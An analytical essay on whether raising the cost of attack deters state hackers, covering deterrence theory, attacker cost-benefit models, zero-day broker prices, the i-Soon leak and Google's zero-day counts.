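# Does raising the cost of attack deter state hackers who have AI tools?

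## What cost imposition means and how to tell whether it worked

Cost imposition is any measure by which a defender tries to make hacking more expensive, slower or riskier, so that the attacker does less of it. Governments and security companies use the phrase mostly about state hackers, meaning the intelligence services, military units and hired groups that break into foreign networks for a government. The measures include stronger defences, public exposure, criminal charges, sanctions and hacking the hackers back. All of them rest on the claim that even a government will hack less if hacking becomes expensive, slow or risky enough. John Bolton, then US national security adviser, made that claim in 2018 when he defended new offensive cyber operations as a way to show adversaries that the cost of attacking the United States was "higher than they want to bear". Jason Healey (2024), in *Measuring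 Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, treats Bolton's words as a standard for judging the policy. Such a strong claim implies a steep fall in attacks by states, and anything less suggests that the policy is not working as its makers expected.

Artificial intelligence can raise or lower the cost of attack. *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) suggested that machine learning might in time give defence a larger role. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) wrote that AI tools were lowering the barrier to entry even further. The question of whether higher costs deter anyone is older than these tools, and its vocabulary comes from the Cold War.

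### Denial, punishment and cost

*The Art of Commitment* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, uses the dictionary definition of deterrence, which is to "prevent from action by fear of consequences". *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, distinguishes this from defence, which beats off an assault rather than making someone afraid to try one. *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, set out to join the two ideas in a single theory. Snyder, as quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions and defence on the enemy's capability. A firewall that blocks an intruder has defended the network, but it hasn't deterred the intruder if they come back the next morning.

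Snyder also distinguished deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which discourages it by threatening harm afterwards. He had armies and nuclear weapons in mind, so denial meant troops who could hold territory and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. Yamashita tabulates the trade-off, drawing on a 1959 paper by Snyder. Punishment threatens enormous damage, but the defender may well be unwilling to inflict it, and the attacker can hardly calculate it in advance. Denial threatens much smaller losses, but they are far more certain and the attacker can estimate them fairly easily. Hacking is similar, in that a well-built network wastes every intruder's time, while a government may not carry out the retaliation it promised.

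Snyder conceded that no "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment was possible, and cost is one reason why. In the usual contrast, as Carleton University's *Deterrence by Denial* gives it, punishment adds costs while denial takes away benefits. Amir Lupovici (2023), in *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, thinks this is too neat, because denial also relies a good deal on costs. Lupovici proposes sorting strategies by whether the defender's means are offensive and whether the defender uses them before or after the unwanted act. Applied to hacking, patching and monitoring are non-offensive and come before the act, while wrecking an attacker's servers ahead of an operation is offensive and also comes before it. Indictments and sanctions are non-offensive and come after the act, and retaliation in kind is offensive and also comes after it. All of these can raise the attacker's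 costs.

Cost imposition therefore overlaps with both denial and punishment, though US policy documents often use the phrase more narrowly. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, quotes a 2017 Defense Science Board definition that pairs "deterrence by denial" with "deterrence by cost imposition", as if the second were simply punishment. Yet the study itself lists making attacks more expensive among the ways to strengthen denial. The wider sense is more useful, because another six months spent on a target is a cost to the hacker whether or not anyone meant it as a penalty. Adding costs to good defences also has a practical purpose. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, published in *per Concordiam*, points out that a highly motivated challenger may attack even when failure is likely,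 and strategists then link denial to punishment.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from "compellence", which gets an adversary to stop or undo something. Compellence is harder because the pressure often has to continue until the adversary acts. State hacking has been going on for decades, and some of the hackers are already inside the networks that defenders want them to leave, so much of what governments call cyber deterrence is an attempt at compellence.

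### What states hack for

A price only means something against the value of the thing bought, and states hack for at least five purposes.

Spying is the most familiar purpose of state hacking. Bolton named China's 2015 intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, as the kind of threat he wanted to deter. Such secrets have no market price, and an intelligence service that loses one way in can look for another. Stealing technology is similar, but the thief keeps a copied design for good, so one success can make up for years of failure. Stealing money is the closest to ordinary business. North Korean hackers do this, taking much of it as cryptocurrency, and a theft that costs more than it brings in has failed at its purpose.

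Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to infrastructure now to disrupt it in a later crisis. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Louise Marie Hurel and Gareth Mott, 2025), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes it from espionage because the intruder keeps the access and hides its purpose instead of taking data out. The Chinese group that Western investigators call Volt Typhoon reportedly got into US communications, transport, energy and water systems this way. Beijing may never use the access, and its value depends largely on how likely Beijing thinks a war is, which network defenders cannot influence.

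Sabotage damages or disables something. In 2017 attackers planted Triton, malware that disables industrial safety systems, at a Saudi oil refinery. The security firm FireEye tied the operation to a Russian government institute. In November 2025 the group that had attacked Ukraine's power grid a decade earlier struck energy sites across Poland, according to RUSI's *From Silos to Statecraft*. Saboteurs often have a deadline. If they want to black out a region during an invasion, a three-month delay may defeat the purpose entirely, while the same delay would matter little to someone stealing aircraft designs.

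### Four outcomes

Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but deterring hackers, as The Strategist argues, is more like deterring crime, which governments never wholly prevent. A yes-or-no verdict would miss most of the interesting cases, so it helps to ask which of four things the attacker did after someone imposed a cost. Stefan Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (2022) has material on all four.

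- *Stopped*: the attacker gives up the aim. The nearest example is APT3, a Chinese group working through a contractor called Boyusec, which disappeared after anonymous researchers unmasked it in 2017.
- *Moved*: the attacker changes target or method. The overwhelming majority of state-linked groups refine their tools and techniques once someone exposes them.
- *Slowed*: the attacker does the same thing later or less often. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian online propaganda outfit, around the 2018 midterm elections, and the agency later regenerated.
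- *Unchanged*: the attacker carries on. About a month after China's president promised in 2015 not to support the hacking of intellectual property, members of a group known as APT40 planted malware at a New Jersey aircraft-servicing company, according to a US indictment.

Friction is the extra work and delay that a defender forces on an attacker without ending the operation. It usually moves or slows the operation. Sanctions also seem to cause friction, since RUSI research reported by Computer Weekly found that they rarely stop operations outright but can make them riskier and less profitable.

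Whether a measure worked depends on which attacker is judged and over what period. APT3 vanished, but Chinese state hacking did not, so what looks like "stopped" for the group is at best "moved" for the government that employed it. For the operation against the Russian propagandists, the result depends on the period. US officials credited offensive operations with stopping Russian disruption of the 2018 vote, which may be fair up to election day, but "slowed" is the better word over several years. Anyone who says a measure worked should name the attacker, the aim and the period.

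### Why success is hard to see

Deterrence is hard to measure because a deterred attack looks the same as one that nobody planned. Schelling saw this difficulty in prisons. A prison meant to confine criminals succeeds when it is full, while a prison meant as a threat succeeds when few people end up inside. But a prison would also be empty in a town with no criminals. Counting indictments or sanctions has the same flaw, because it includes the times the threat failed and leaves out the times it worked.

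Booth and Reddie tried to get around this problem with a wargame called Tantalus. Each player picks an action, receives any threats from the other players, and can then change the action if a threat applies to it. Because players choose before they see any threats, the researchers can record what each would have done without them. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats dissuaded players from cyber attacks about as often as from conventional ones. But players made such threats far less often when they faced cyber attacks, apparently because they took intrusions for granted. Threats to launch a cyber attack changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did.

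This is the most direct evidence we have that someone planning a cyber attack can be deterred, which many people doubt. Booth and Reddie accept that it is uncertain how far the result applies to a real intelligence service. The game also tests a threat that arrives just before a single act, whereas most state hacking is continuous and seldom involves an explicit threat.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to work from trends, which are hard to measure when some operations go undetected. Healey proposes plotting the frequency and severity of state attacks over time, much as economists plot output, and argues that the direction of the trend matters more than precision. He reasons that the attacks policymakers most want to prevent are brazen and damaging, and therefore visible, and that defenders' ability to see the rest probably stays near an average over the medium term. This argument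 is reasonable for sabotage but much weaker for spying and pre-positioning, which depend on staying hidden. Some forms of cost imposition also change what defenders can see. A group that replaces its tools after exposure may drop out of the statistics for a while, and would then look the same on a chart as a group that had stopped attacking.

The existing counts are also limited. One academic database lists 429 state incidents from 2000 to 2020, with the yearly number falling from about 2017. Healey declines to call that deterrence, because the count ignores severity. His example is SolarWinds, a Russian campaign that infected up to 18,000 organisations through a software supplier and actively exploited more than 100. The database would probably record it as one incident with a severity of perhaps 4 out of 10.

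Other events can also reduce attacks. Chinese intrusions fell sharply around the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, and later bounced back. A fall like that could come from diplomacy, a change of priorities in Beijing, better concealment or a quieter year in world politics. Healey suggests two checks. One is to plot state attacks separately from ordinary cybercrime. If crime falls and state attacks do not, networks have become safer but states remain undeterred. The other is to compare countries. If incidents keep rising in, say, Japan, which did not adopt the US measures, the case for crediting those measures with an American decline gets stronger. Neither check is conclusive. Better defences are themselves a form of deterrence by denial, so the first check can't fully separate safer networks from deterrence. In the second, attackers driven out of American networks may have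 moved to Japanese ones.

Hurel and Mott are similarly cautious after reviewing the literature and consulting eight experts. They find it hard to establish credibly that any particular measure caused any particular outcome, and they call it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure. Some measures may still have worked without anyone being able to show it.

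With so little to settle the argument, several schools of thought persist, and Hurel and Mott count five. The first draws on nuclear strategy, and its supporters want clear red lines backed by overwhelming retaliation. Sceptics reply that state hacking is mostly intelligence work, for which threats of punishment are poorly suited. Supporters of persistent engagement, the US doctrine of continuously contesting hostile hackers in their own networks, would rather wear opponents down than threaten them. The resilience school wants systems that absorb an attack and recover quickly, so that attackers gain less. Supporters of cross-domain deterrence would respond to hacking with any tool a state has, from diplomacy to military force.

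Hurel and Mott favour the cross-domain approach, with governments running long campaigns tailored to each adversary. They object that relying on resilience alone lets attackers escape the consequences, and the Stimson Center (2025) agrees that defence and resilience have not been enough without more accountability for attackers. Their objection depends on attackers noticing the costs and caring about them. Soesanto doubts this, writing that attackers probably weigh costs and benefits differently from one another and over time, "if calculating them at all".

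## When a higher price changes an attacker's decision

Suppose that state hackers do weigh costs against benefits. Their choice then comes down to a short sum, which Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, write as

U = p × q × V − C

V is the target's value to the attacker, and p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching it. The factor q, between 0 and 1, measures how genuine and useful the attacker expects the stolen material to be, since a file may be out of date or planted. C is the cost of the operation. U is the attacker's expected overall gain, and a rational attacker goes ahead as long as U is above zero.

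V is the asset's value to the attacker, which can be very different from its value to the owner. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues give the example of a patent that cost its owner $1 million and is worth far more to a competitor who already has the factories and customers to exploit it. A defender who bases the security budget on what an asset cost to build may badly underestimate how hard someone will try to get it.

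Defenders can change several terms in the calculation. Patching lowers p, decoys and false data lower q, and forcing intruders to do extra work raises C. C can also include a threat of punishment, measured as the size of the harm multiplied by the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will inflict it.

### The same squeeze on a gang and a state

This example uses invented figures and sets q at 1 for simplicity. A criminal gang is considering an attack on a target worth $2 million to it. The attack would cost $50,000 and have a 10% chance of success, so the gang expects to take $200,000 on average, a gain of $150,000 after costs. Then the defender hardens the network, which halves the chance of success to 5% and doubles the cost to $100,000. The expected take is now also $100,000, so the gang has no reason to attack.

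A state might spend $50 million on an attempt to get something worth $5 billion to it, also with a 10% chance of success. Its expected net gain is $450 million. After the same hardening, the attempt costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success, but the expected net gain is still $150 million. At that cost, the state does better to leave the target alone only if its chance of success falls below 2% ($100 million divided by $5 billion).

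The state keeps attacking after the gang stops because its expected take was ten times its cost, while the gang's was only four times. Halving p and doubling C cuts that ratio to a quarter, which brings the gang down to one and leaves the state at two and a half. If the state had been paying $125 million for its 10% chance, the same changes would have stopped it too, even with the same V. A large V makes a high ratio likely, but a state whose operation is already expensive and unlikely to work is about as easy to deter as a gang.

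Cantelli-Forti and colleagues argue that V can be "effectively unbounded" for an adversary on a mission. In that case, they say, decoys can't make the attack cost more than it is worth, and the defender gets only delay and intelligence about the attacker. Their experiment and argument concern decoys, but the same reasoning applies to any measure that works by adding to C, because no finite cost can exceed an unlimited V.

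No government places an infinite value on one network, though, or it would send every hacker it had against it. Delaying an attacker can also matter more than it seems, because V often falls after a certain date. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) make this point in *Timing of cyber conflict* about Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. To the attackers, holding up Iran's enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a nuclear weapon than afterwards.

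The threat of punishment could in principle deter an attack that hardening can't. Suppose the defender's government threatens sanctions that would cost the attacking state $2 billion. If the state thinks there is a 10% chance that they will follow, the threat adds $200 million to C and turns a $150 million gain from attacking the hardened target into a $50 million loss. If the state puts the chance at 5%, the threat adds only $100 million and the attack still gains it $50 million. The effect depends entirely on the state's estimate, which the defender can't observe. The sanctions must also be conditional on this attack, because sanctions that will stay in place whatever the state does add nothing to C.

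### Trying again

Even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. This assumes that the odds are the same each time and that no attempt affects the next, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) develops a full model of this decision, adapted from a Cold War problem, posed at the RAND Corporation around 1951, about weapons getting through to a defended target. The attacker makes y attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability s, and a success is worth G. The expected gain is G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y. Since the attacker only needs to get in once, each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If s is below 1 − e^(−c/G), even the first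 attempt isn't worth its cost. With c at $100 million and G at $5 billion, as for the state above, that threshold is 1.98%, almost the same as the 2% for a single attempt.

Above the threshold, the number of tries worth making changes in a surprising way. These are the model's results for the same state:

| Chance that one try succeeds | Tries worth making | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
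| 20% | 11 | 91% |
| 10% | 16 | 81% |
| 5% | 18 | 60% |
| 3% | 14 | 35% |
| under 2% | 0 | 0% |

As the defence improves, the state at first makes more attempts, because it needs more to be reasonably sure of getting in. Its effort peaks when each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, and then it gives up quite quickly. The chance of a break-in falls throughout, from 91% to 60% while attempts are rising, so a defender who judged the policy by counting attacks would think it was failing. Ebel and Mitra compare this rise and fall in effort to an arms race that one side eventually abandons. Lillethun and Sharma (2024) find a related pattern in *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, a model of two countries in which spending is heaviest when the contest is worth about the same to both sides.

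The table's figures are for an attacker that pays for all the tries in advance. A state that can stop as soon as it gets in does even better. It gains on average by trying again as long as a try is worth more than it costs, and with a 5% chance of success each try is worth $250 million. On average it would need 20 tries, spending $2 billion for a $5 billion prize.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent, and real ones often aren't. A failed try can warn the defender. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains that an attacker who uses a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker hasn't yet fixed, can "burn" it, because defenders who detect the attack may find and repair the flaw. If each failure halved the odds of the next try, ten tries starting at 5% would succeed just under 10% of the time, instead of 40%. Tries can also fail together. Suppose the 5% means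 one network in twenty has a flaw the attacker knows how to use. Ten tries against the same network that all rely on that flaw are hardly better than one.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which may show them which security software the target runs so that they can avoid it on the second try. Whether repetition helps the attacker therefore depends a lot on who learns more from a failure. The 40% is about right or even too low if the defender never notices the failures, but it can be far too high if the defender investigates each one. This is a good reason to pay for detecting failed attacks.

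### Why a big budget still runs out

A state that expects to gain $150 million from an attack may still pass it up, because the people it would use could do more valuable work elsewhere. Rebecca Slayton argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 International Security policy brief, that skilled labour accounts for most of the cost to both attacker and defender, far more than technology. Her example is Stuxnet, which she attributes to the United States and Israel. The attackers needed people who could find zero-days and people who understood uranium enrichment. They also needed to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Engineers don't generally keep that information on a computer, so getting it took expensive and risky spying on the ground.

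A government can release another $100 million in an afternoon, but it needs more than a year to build another team like that. Suppose a service has one team free, and a hardened target would now bring in $150 million instead of $450 million. If a second target would bring in $300 million, the service will now send the team there, even though attacking the first would still be profitable. Of the four outcomes, this is an attacker *moved*, and it can happen at a much lower price than the one that would stop the attacker altogether. It depends on teams being scarce, because a service with two teams free would attack both targets.

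Zero-days are scarce in a different way, because one may stop working after it is used. Axelrod and Iliev model the owner's choice of when to use one with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that a tool used now will still work next year, and persistence is the chance that a tool left unused will. Low stealth is a reason to save the tool for something important, while low persistence is a reason to use it at once.

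They illustrate this with a die, so that each year's stakes are a roll from 1 to 6. If persistence is 80%, stealth is 40%, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today, the owner should use the tool only on a 3 or higher. If persistence is just 10% and stealth 5%, the owner should use it on any roll. In politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, then by their formula the owner should save the tool with 80% persistence for the top three.

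Two similar defences can therefore have opposite effects on when a state attacks. Better monitoring makes the state's tools less stealthy, so it saves them for important targets and attacks ordinary ones somewhat less. Finding and fixing flaws faster makes its tools less persistent, which gives the state a reason to use them before they stop working. Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet was a case of this. It relied on four zero-days and probably had low persistence, but its makers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and they used it early. Patching is still worth doing because it stops tools from working, but it may bring attacks forward for a while.

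Stuxnet also shows that attackers may go ahead even when an attack costs them more than it costs the defender. Slayton thinks the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay at about six months. The attack still happened because the programme was worth far more to both sides than either had spent. Making attacks expensive relative to defence is a sensible aim for defenders, but attackers decide by comparing an attack's cost to them (C) with its value to them (V).

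### What deterrence costs the defender

The best-known model of how much a defender should spend leaves out the attacker's decision. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that starts with some chance of a breach and can lower it by spending on security, with each extra dollar helping less than the last. The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, they found that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. A firm expecting to lose $1 million would spend at most about $370,000, and usually much less. *Investing in Cybersecurity* restates this rule.

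Gordon and Loeb's model holds the threat fixed. A firm can make a break-in less likely to succeed, but it can't discourage anyone from trying. Gordon and Loeb also say the model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, so it suits a company protecting its customer list but is a poor guide for defending a power grid against a foreign government.

When Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who responds to defenses, the defender needs to spend more. They define the "price of deterrence" as the spending that lowers each attempt's chance of success until no attempt is worthwhile. In one of their illustrations, a break-in costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, a unit of effort costs either side 1, and a single attempt on an undefended system succeeds 75% of the time. Deterring the attacker takes about 6.9 units of effort, while the 37% rule would allow at most about 2.8, which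 is 37% of the expected loss of 7.5. In other cases, a rational defender may spend nearly the whole value of the potential loss.

Half-measures can be bad value in this model because making a very weak system moderately strong draws more attempts. In another of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a successful attack costs the defender $100,000 and is worth the same to the attacker, and each try costs $10,000. If a single try would succeed less than about 80% of the time before any spending on defense, the defender should pay the full price of deterrence. Above that, deterrence is too expensive and the defender should spend nothing. With a different curve relating spending to risk, some middle amount can be best. A government can't easily tell which curve it is on, so this all-or-nothing rule is hard to use as advice. It is more useful to know that the first improvements may be worth less than they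 seem.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate preventing a break-in from ending it quickly. They have AI systems in mind, but the model is a race to find a flaw, which could be in any software. The defender finds and fixes flaws at a rate m. If the attacker gets there first, the defender closes the breach at a rate μ, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. Each unit of the attacker's effort costs c_A and adds r to the attacker's own rate of finding the flaw, and v is what access is worth per unit of time. The attacker gives up when

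m × μ ≥ v × r / c_A

The attacker's first small unit of effort has a chance of about r/m of winning the race, and winning is worth v/μ, so the expected return is vr/(mμ). If that return is no more than the cost, c_A, the attacker has no reason to start. A defender who doubles the speed of repair can therefore deter the attacker with half the rate of discovery.

The cheapest way to meet the condition depends on what each kind of improvement costs. Call the right-hand side θ, and let κ be the price of raising m by one unit and η the price of raising μ by one. The defender already has rates m₀ and δ. When both need raising, the least cost of deterrence is

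2√(κ × η × θ) − κ × m₀ − η × δ

Majumdar and Chavan give an example with κ at 0.6, η at 1.2, both starting rates at 1, v at 4, r at 1 and c_A at 0.6. Deterring the attacker costs 2.58 if the defender improves both rates and 3.40 if it improves discovery alone. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real attacks, but whatever the numbers are, the main term in the cost of improving both rates grows with the square root of the value of access to the attacker. If access becomes a hundred times as valuable, that term rises only tenfold, while the cost to a defender who can improve only one rate rises roughly a hundredfold. Being able to improve both rates therefore helps a good deal against a state that wants access very badly.

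Deterring an attacker isn't always worth the money, even when it is possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that buying deterrence is the best choice if κ is no more than L/(2θ), where L is what a break-in costs the defender per unit of time, or if repair is cheap enough by a similar test. A larger v raises θ and makes both tests harder to pass, so a sensible defender is most likely to put up with the keenest attackers. For example, if v is 4, L is 8, κ is 1.5, η is 2 and every other attacker and baseline value is 1, the defender pays to improve both discovery and repair, and attackers still get in a third of the time.

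This model suits some kinds of state hacking better than others. Spies who read an agency's email, or soldiers who keep hidden access to a power grid, gain more the longer a break-in lasts, so quick repair removes much of the benefit. A thief who copies an aircraft design or an AI model needs access only until the copy is finished, and repairing the hole a week later doesn't reduce what the thief gained. Deterring that kind of theft depends mostly on m.

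It also has only one target, as do Ebel and Mitra's model and Gordon and Loeb's. An attacker who gives up in these models has no one else to attack, but a real hacking unit will usually try the next network on its list when an operation is no longer worthwhile. So a cost high enough to deter attackers from one organisation may only send them to another.

### Habit, prestige and mistakes

Ebel and Mitra assign the attacker a separate cost for each attempt, and they acknowledge that real costs include large fixed ones. Fixed costs matter a great deal for a state. A service that has already recruited, trained and equipped a hacking unit pays its salaries whether or not it attacks anyone, so one more operation costs far less than the average operation. The unit's managers also have a budget to justify, and officials with orders to collect secrets from an industry may go on collecting after the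 secrets stop being worth the effort. None of these models accounts for habit, which can keep an attacker going long after the costs exceed the expected gains.

Governments also hack because they want others to see it. After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, and errors in the malware suggested that it was written in a hurry. Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran felt it had to show audiences at home and abroad that it wasn't passive. One can count prestige as part of V, and they do treat the stakes as high. But if V includes whatever a government cares about at the time, almost any attack passes the test and the formula predicts little.

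Attackers can also misjudge the cost. Stuxnet's code escaped from its target, and Axelrod and Iliev think its makers may not have given enough weight to the consequences for themselves, including the precedent it set for sabotaging industry by computer. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, argues that American military leaders and policymakers also underestimate the cost of attacking. They think the attacker has the advantage because they lump spying and disruption together with operations that degrade an opponent's systems. Those operations take much more skill and, in Smythe's view, favour the defence. A government that underestimates the cost in this way will attack even when the cost outweighs the benefit, and raising the cost won't deter it until someone there notices.

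*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a defender gains by knowing how the attacker weighs costs and benefits. The researchers simulated 1,000 versions of a dispute in which one state might launch a cyber attack on another's critical infrastructure. The defender had five possible measures, ranging from sharing intelligence with allies to hacking back. The costs and probabilities came from published work and from seven analysts, some of them junior, so the rankings of particular measures don't mean very much, but the contrast between two ways of running the model is more informative.

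In the first, the defender had only a rough probability that each measure would dissuade the attacker. Public warnings and offensive hacking ranked among the best options in some runs and among the worst in others, because a threat that fails to dissuade does nothing to limit the damage. In the second, the defender knew the attacker's pay-offs and could pick the cheapest measure that would deter an attack, so attacks became rare. Vonk and colleagues say that policymakers usually don't know what their adversaries want or how they decide. Without that knowledge, a government can't tell whether a measure has cut a rival's expected gain from $450 million to $150 million or pushed it below zero, and has to infer this from what the hackers do next.

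## Stronger defences and what state hackers did in response

Governments can see some of how a rival's hackers respond when computers get harder to break into, even though they can't see the rival's estimates. Over the past decade, companies have made phones and browsers much safer, and many now run software to detect intruders. State groups have kept hacking, but they now often get in through other equipment, and some of their tools have probably become more expensive.

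### The attacker's bill

Defenders can make it harder or more expensive for an attacker to find a flaw, build a tool that exploits it reliably, stay hidden after getting in, and replace the tool when someone detects it.

Better-written software gives attackers fewer flaws to exploit. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, the annual zero-day review by Google's threat-intelligence group, traced about 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 to memory-handling mistakes. Some newer programming languages prevent most of these mistakes, so a company that rewrites its code in one of them forces attackers to look for other kinds of flaws. The Google researchers also expect AI to help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster.

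Extra layers of protection make tools harder to build, because the attacker may need a separate flaw for each layer. Late in 2025 the same researchers obtained a tool for breaking into SonicWall devices, which connect remote employees to an office network. The tool could use one flaw to get past the login, another to run commands on the device, and a zero-day to take full control. SonicWall had already fixed the command flaw in March 2024 and the login flaw in January 2025. The zero-day worked only for someone who could already run commands on the device, so if the owner had installed those updates, the attacker would have had to find another way in first.

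Fast patching does less against flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the annual report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), the first attack came on average seven days before the fix. Patching quickly still shortens how long a tool works, which adds to attackers' replacement costs.

Better detection raises the cost of staying hidden, which can be a large part of what attackers spend. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analysed Stuxnet, estimated that more than half of its development cost went on hiding it, according to Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013). Detection also spreads the cost of a tool over fewer targets. For example, a tool that cost $2 million to build would cost $50,000 per target if it worked on 40 targets before anyone noticed, but $500,000 per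 target if defenders caught it after four, even though the flaw was no harder to find. The benefit to defenders depends on the first victim telling others, because a tool that one company has caught may still work on another.

Defenders have little influence over an attacker's other costs. These include a hacking unit's fixed costs, which Matthew Monte, a security expert quoted by Smythe, lists as targeting, research, engineering, software development and training. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations adds the intelligence gathering behind an attack, though it is hard to say what share of a spy agency's budget belongs to any one operation. Smeets reported in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* that specialists disagree, partly for these reasons, even about whether cyber weapons are getting cheaper.

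### What flaws and break-ins sell for

Brokers buy zero-days from independent researchers and resell them, mainly to governments, and some publish the most they will pay. Zerodium, one of the best known, offered up to $500,000 in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and up to $2 million in 2019. Its top price for an exploit of Google's Chrome browser rose from $80,000 to $500,000 over the same period. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits.

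Better security is the most obvious explanation for such large increases, since a phone that takes three flaws to break into should cost more to attack than one that takes a single flaw. These are the brokers' maximum offers, though, and researchers may receive much less. Two brokers' lists also aren't directly comparable, and part of the rise probably comes from more governments wanting to buy. Supply also affects prices. In late 2019 Zerodium began offering more for Android flaws than for iPhone flaws, and in 2020 it stopped buying several kinds of iPhone flaw for a few months because researchers were sending it too many.

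The lists also leave out what a state pays when its own staff find the flaws. A tool may also work many times, so a $7 million iPhone tool used on 100 people costs $70,000 per person. That is little to a state pursuing a secret worth billions to it, but it might matter to a police force watching many dissidents.

The prices of actual break-ins are much harder to find, but some became public in February 2024, when someone posted more than 570 internal files, images and chat messages from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for China's police and intelligence services. Stealing data from Vietnam's economy ministry appears to have earned i-Soon $55,000, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry*. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in an indictment that i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully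 hacked, and more for analysing the contents. Its software cost from ¥30,000 to ¥800,000, or up to a little over €100,000, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 4* from the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. Some of the software may not have worked, since a New York Times report reprinted by the Star Tribune describes a $100,000 program for spreading disinformation on X that i-Soon's notes listed as "under maintenance".

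Dakota Cary, a researcher at the security company SentinelLabs, called the Vietnamese fee "pretty damn cheap". He thought it reflected the number of buyers and sellers and the target's poor security, and that defenders should try to push the price up as far as they can, which is the simplest form of cost imposition. But a fee isn't the same as a cost, since i-Soon could sell the same skills repeatedly. The indictment lists at least 43 bureaus of the two services as customers. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) describes fierce competition, low wages and trouble finding qualified staff, so the fees may have been low because the company was desperate for work.

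Charging only for successful break-ins also shifts the risk of failure from the ministry to the contractor. If an inbox earns $75,000 and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the contractor earns an average of $7,500 per attempt. If better security cuts the chance to 5%, the average falls to $3,750, and the contractor loses money if attempts cost more than that. A contractor on these terms will give up on a well-defended target long before the ministry that hired it would, just as the criminal gang in the earlier example gave up before the state did.

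i-Soon's chats contain something like this. Two employees discussed hacking NATO and apparently decided that it was too hard or "not worth it", and one of them said the client had already tried. But the same employee said that the client wasn't very interested, and BfV found that customers had turned down material about NATO's secretary general. NATO's defences may have put the company off, or there may simply have been no buyer. Even if the defences did it, only i-Soon was *stopped*, and China's intelligence services had plenty of other people to ask.

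### Counting zero-days and intruders

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. Google updates its figures as people discover older attacks. It first counted 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and has since raised those figures to 78 and 100, so the 2025 count will probably rise too.

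| Zero-days that attackers used | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In business software and equipment | about 36 | 36 | 43 |
| In phone operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| By Chinese state-linked groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| By criminal groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google could say who was behind only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted in 2025. It attributed 18 of those to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools mainly to governments, or to the vendors' customers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Criminals used another nine, which leaves about 15 for state espionage groups, roughly a third of the attributed total and a sixth of all 90. This was the first year Google attributed more to the vendors than to the state groups. Governments aren't necessarily using fewer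 zero-days, because a government that can't build a tool can now buy one.

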